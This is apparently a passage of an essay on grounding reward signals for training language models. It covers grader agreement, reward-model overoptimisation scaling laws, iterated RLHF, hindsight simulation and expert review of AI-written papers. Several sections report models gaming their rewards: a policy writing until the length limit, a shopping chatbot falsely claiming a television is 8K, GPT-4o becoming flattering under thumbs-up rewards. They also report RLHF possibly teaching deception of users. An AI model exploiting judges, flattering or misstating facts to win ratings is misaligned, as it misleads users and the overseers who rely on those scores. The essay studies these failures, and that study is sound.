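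The grader scores almost as high as another expert, but always declaring a tie would score at least 50% on this measure. Experts score 20.8 points above 50% and the grader scores 15.7 points above it, about three quarters as much. The average also includes easy cases, such as those involving GPT-4o, whose work beat the professional's only 12.5% of the time. A grader could often agree with the experts on these by always choosing the professional.

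Both kinds of agreement were lower for more capable models. The grader also agreed less with experts about the work of OpenAI's strongest models, which fits other evidence that language models favour their own answers. These results are discouraging for training, because the answers to a prompt all come from the same policy and are probably harder to tell apart than a model's work and a professional's.

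Experts also disagree about research papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. About half of the variation in review scores was subjective. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

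These last two figures are consistent if each committee accepts a quarter of the papers. If each committee accepts half of the papers the other accepts, then 12.5% of all papers get in only with the first committee and another 12.5% only with the second, so the committees disagree on 25%. They agree on the other 75% mostly because they reject the same weak papers. Training depends more on telling good answers from slightly better ones, a kind of judgement on which the committees agreed much less.

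Disagreement between reviewers matters less if it averages out. Suppose half of the variation in a reviewer's score comes from the paper and half from that reviewer's independent taste. If $k$ reviews are averaged, the paper accounts for $k/(k+1)$ of the variation, or 80% with four reviews. A predictor can achieve some of this averaging without four reviews of every answer, because it learns from many similar answers. But if all the reviewers share a bias, the predictor will learn it too.

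Predicting who wins is also easier than predicting by how much. A comparison records every loss the same way, whatever its severity. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts how serious GPT-5's failures were in the cases it had lost to a professional. The experts judged about 3% of the failures catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis, and another 26% or so bad. In 23% of cases they thought GPT-5's work was better. Most of the rest was usable but weaker than the professional's.

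Catastrophic failures may be too rare for a predictor to learn from. If a model loses half of 10,000 comparisons and 3% of the losses are catastrophic, the data contain about 150 such failures, or three or four per occupation. Unless developers collect more of them, a predictor could be accurate on average and still give too little weight to the errors that are most important for a grounded score to capture.

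*GDPval* also gives each task a dollar value, which is the hours a professional needs multiplied by the median wage. In the public set of 220 tasks, the values range from about \$13 to \$4,114. A developer could use them as rough weights for prompts. But they measure what the work costs rather than how much it matters, and a ten-minute decision about a drug dose can matter more than a week spent on a slide deck.

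### When training exploits the predictor

Even an accurate predictor can be a poor reward, because training favours the answers with the highest predicted values. Suppose each prediction is the sum of the answer's true value and an independent error, each with a standard deviation of 1. If we draw 1,000 answers and keep the one with the highest prediction, its prediction will be about 4.6 above average, but its true value will be only about 2.3 above average. The chosen answer is still good, but half of its predicted advantage is error.

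Errors do more damage if the policy moves towards answers unlike those in the predictor's training data. The predicted reward can then keep rising while the true value falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. This happened when GRM-llama-3B rewarded length and its policy learned to write until it reached the limit. The judge models that gave credit for half-met rubric criteria were also vulnerable.

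Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect without collecting human judgements. A fixed "gold" reward model played the part of the human judges. The researchers trained other reward models on its judgements, optimised policies against these, and tracked the gold reward. With reinforcement learning, it followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

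Here $d$ measures how far the policy has drifted from its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, for example:

| Drift $d$ | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 8 | 12.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.79 | 1.35 | 0.00 |

The gain peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. For any values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the formula implies that the gain falls back to zero once $d$ is about 2.7 times its value at the peak. A developer who can see only the predicted reward gets no warning of this decline.

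In these experiments, the usual penalty for drift raised the predicted reward at a given amount of drift but did not measurably improve the gold reward. The penalty can keep a policy from drifting too far, as stopping early would, but the developer still has to know how much drift to allow.

DPO is also prone to overoptimization, although it trains no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same formula fitted the win rates, as judged by GPT-4, of models trained with DPO and related methods. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in win rates.

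More scores should postpone the peak, but no one can yet calculate by how much, so developers can't work out how many judgements a training run of a given length requires. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 study varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for their effect.

One remedy is to collect fresh judgements as the policy changes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model, then a new policy.

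After one round, the gold reward eventually fell below zero as the policy drifted, but after four rounds it stayed positive even with a lot of drift. The best approach trained each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarted the policy from its original version. Pooling the comparisons gave the last reward model four times as much data as the first. But using only the latest 1,000 comparisons also helped substantially, so part of the improvement came from fresher data.

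Even with fresh judgements, most of the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. When the researchers continued from the previous policy instead of restarting, the policy often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation. Corrections may therefore come too late for a developer who updates one policy continuously.

At *GDPval*'s price, 4,000 comparisons would cost about \$344,000, so periodic human judgements look affordable. But the policy had only 410 million parameters, and much larger models may behave differently. The gold reward model was also correct by definition, so the experiment didn't test what happens if the judge is wrong, only whether fresh data can bring a predictor closer to its judge, which it did.

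Training can exploit people's errors as well as a model's. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many cheaply generated papers for peer review and report only the acceptances. If a worthless paper has a 5% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 50 of them has a 92% chance of getting at least one accepted. Reinforcement learning would then make the model more likely to write papers like the accepted one.

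### Judging after the consequences

One way to make people harder to fool is to show them what happens when someone acts on an answer. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call their version reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Their main example is a shopping chatbot that is given the features of three products. The customer, who might want a television with 8K resolution, has to ask the chatbot about them.

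In ordinary RLHF, the judge rates the conversation as soon as it ends. A chatbot that falsely claims a television has 8K resolution may get a high rating because the customer expects a good purchase. In hindsight simulation, a language model first simulates what the customer would decide and what would follow, so the judge learns that the television isn't 8K before rating the conversation.

The simulation has to be independent of what the chatbot told the customer, so that the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating. This holds even if the simulation contains mistakes, because the chatbot's claims don't affect them.

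Liang and colleagues measured the outcome by a "true utility", which is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase fails the customer's requirement. If the purchase meets the requirement, the utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who pays \$1,600 when the cheapest suitable television costs \$1,000 gets a utility of 0.63.

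A 70-billion-parameter language model played both the customers and the judges during training, which used 10,000 comparisons. On a scale from −1 to 1, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot trained with PPO on immediate feedback had an average rating of 0.97 but a true utility of −0.71. Training on hindsight feedback instead lowered the rating to 0.41 but raised the utility to 0.18. When the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes used for hindsight, the utility was still 0.12.

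The researchers then tested two DPO-trained chatbots on 200 people. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy, then again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could also return the product, and the study counted returns as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
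| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally before they knew the outcome, so collecting more ratings at that point would not have shown which was better. The experiment is strong evidence that when people judge can matter as much as how they express the judgement. But it covered only ten shopping scenarios, and a language model provided the training feedback.

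Shopping is also unusually easy to judge in hindsight. A product either has a feature or lacks it, so a program could compute the true utility and serve as the reward. By contrast, a report on whether a city should subsidise heat pumps has consequences that take years to appear and depend on much besides the report.

*RLHS* includes a theorem about how much the delay matters. Suppose the judge sees $N$ steps of consequences, each step's value lies between $\underline r$ and $\bar r$, and later steps count less by a factor of $\gamma$. The consequences still unseen can change the difference between two outcomes by at most

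$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

If a step is a month, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and values lie between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 at the start, 2.5 after one year and 0.7 after two years. Simulating the consequences avoids the wait, but a simulation of a heat-pump subsidy would itself be a difficult forecast that someone would have to check.

Hindsight can also miss some failures. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information. If the chatbot had wrongly told them that no suitable television existed, they would have missed a good purchase and never found out. Liang and colleagues mention theoretical work suggesting that RLHF can teach an assistant to deceive users who can't fully observe what it does, and the same could happen when users never see the consequences.

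Hindsight alone does not create a common unit either. In *RLHS*, buying the wrong television counts as −1 whether it cost \$900 or \$1,900, and training uses only the judge's choice between two conversations. A developer could instead ask customers how much money the advice gained or lost them, which they could answer far more reliably after the purchase than before it.

A company with real users could also look at what they do later, such as whether they return a product or ask for help again. Chatbot companies usually collect more immediate feedback. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said the update included an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks usually record how an answer felt to read, so using them as a reward can encourage flattery, as immediate ratings in the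 shop can.

### Researchers marking answers to their own questions

In research, the closest thing to hindsight may be the judgement of an expert who has already spent months on the same question. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question concerned the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike the data it was built on. Each agent had six days, \$3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if they were conference submissions.

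The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. One agent tested a few possible signals for its detector and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The other agent relied on a small set of hand-picked traits.

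Judging at this level took experts days, which is why Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers. GRPO with eight answers per prompt would need eight such reviews for every prompt at every training step. If most attempts scored 1 or 2, the scores would also give little guidance on how to improve. The written reasons would be more useful, because a developer could turn a complaint about hand-picked data into a criterion for judging later papers.

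The grades may be too harsh. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. They also co-wrote the study, whose core team is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. But the flaws were serious, and a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions reproduced nearly all of them. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

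AI reviewers were cheaper and more lenient than the experts. The agents repeatedly sent their drafts to a separate copy of the model that acted as a referee. It never accepted a paper, but it usually returned a "weak reject", while the experts were much more negative. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could drive rapid progress through reinforcement learning. Their data can't show whether the referee was reliable, because both papers were bad and it might have rejected good ones too.

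### Answers beyond the judge's ability

The authors could judge these papers well partly because they already had better answers. If training succeeds, the policy will eventually produce work that its judges could not have produced.

People can often recognise work that is better than their own, but this depends on the flaws being visible. Suppose two research reports are identical except that one uses a statistical method wrongly, and the judge doesn't know the method. She gives both the same score, or may prefer the flawed report if the error makes its conclusion clearer. Her score reflects the flaws she can find in the time available, so training on it removes those flaws and leaves the others, or makes the others more common if they help a report look good.

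The lower agreement about stronger models in *GDPval* could be an early sign of this. It could also mean that the model's work and the professional's were close in quality, and the agreement figures are consistent with both explanations. Presentation clearly affected the verdicts. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work more carefully, mostly for formatting, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Professionals have good reason to care about formatting, but it is much easier to check than a calculation spread over several files.

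Trying out an answer can show how good it is even when nobody fully understands it. For example, an engineer can test whether a bridge design holds its load without being able to invent the design. But for most work scored by judgement, such a test is slow or impossible, so a developer has to help the judge examine the answer itself.

A language model can help human judges by listing possible flaws in the work. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders and colleagues, 2022) showed that such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. Kirgis and colleagues provide indirect evidence about much harder work. The AI referee raised many of the experts' main criticisms, including the hand-picked traits and the conclusion drawn from a few failed signals. But it listed them alongside many minor complaints, and the agents gave the major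 and minor points similar weight.

This suggests that a model could find possible flaws and an expert could decide how much each one matters, which comparisons leave out. It is less clear whether this would work on tasks beyond the expert's own ability, because the experts in this study found the serious flaws unaided. Nobody tested whether the AI's list would have saved them time or changed their scores. A model that shares the policy's blind spots will also miss the errors they cause.

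A developer could test such help by planting errors of known seriousness, including some that experts usually miss, in good reports. Experts would then score the reports with and without the model's list. The test should record both how many errors the experts find and how far their scores fall, because an expert who notices a serious error, such as a wrong dose, but takes off only one point has not given a grounded score.
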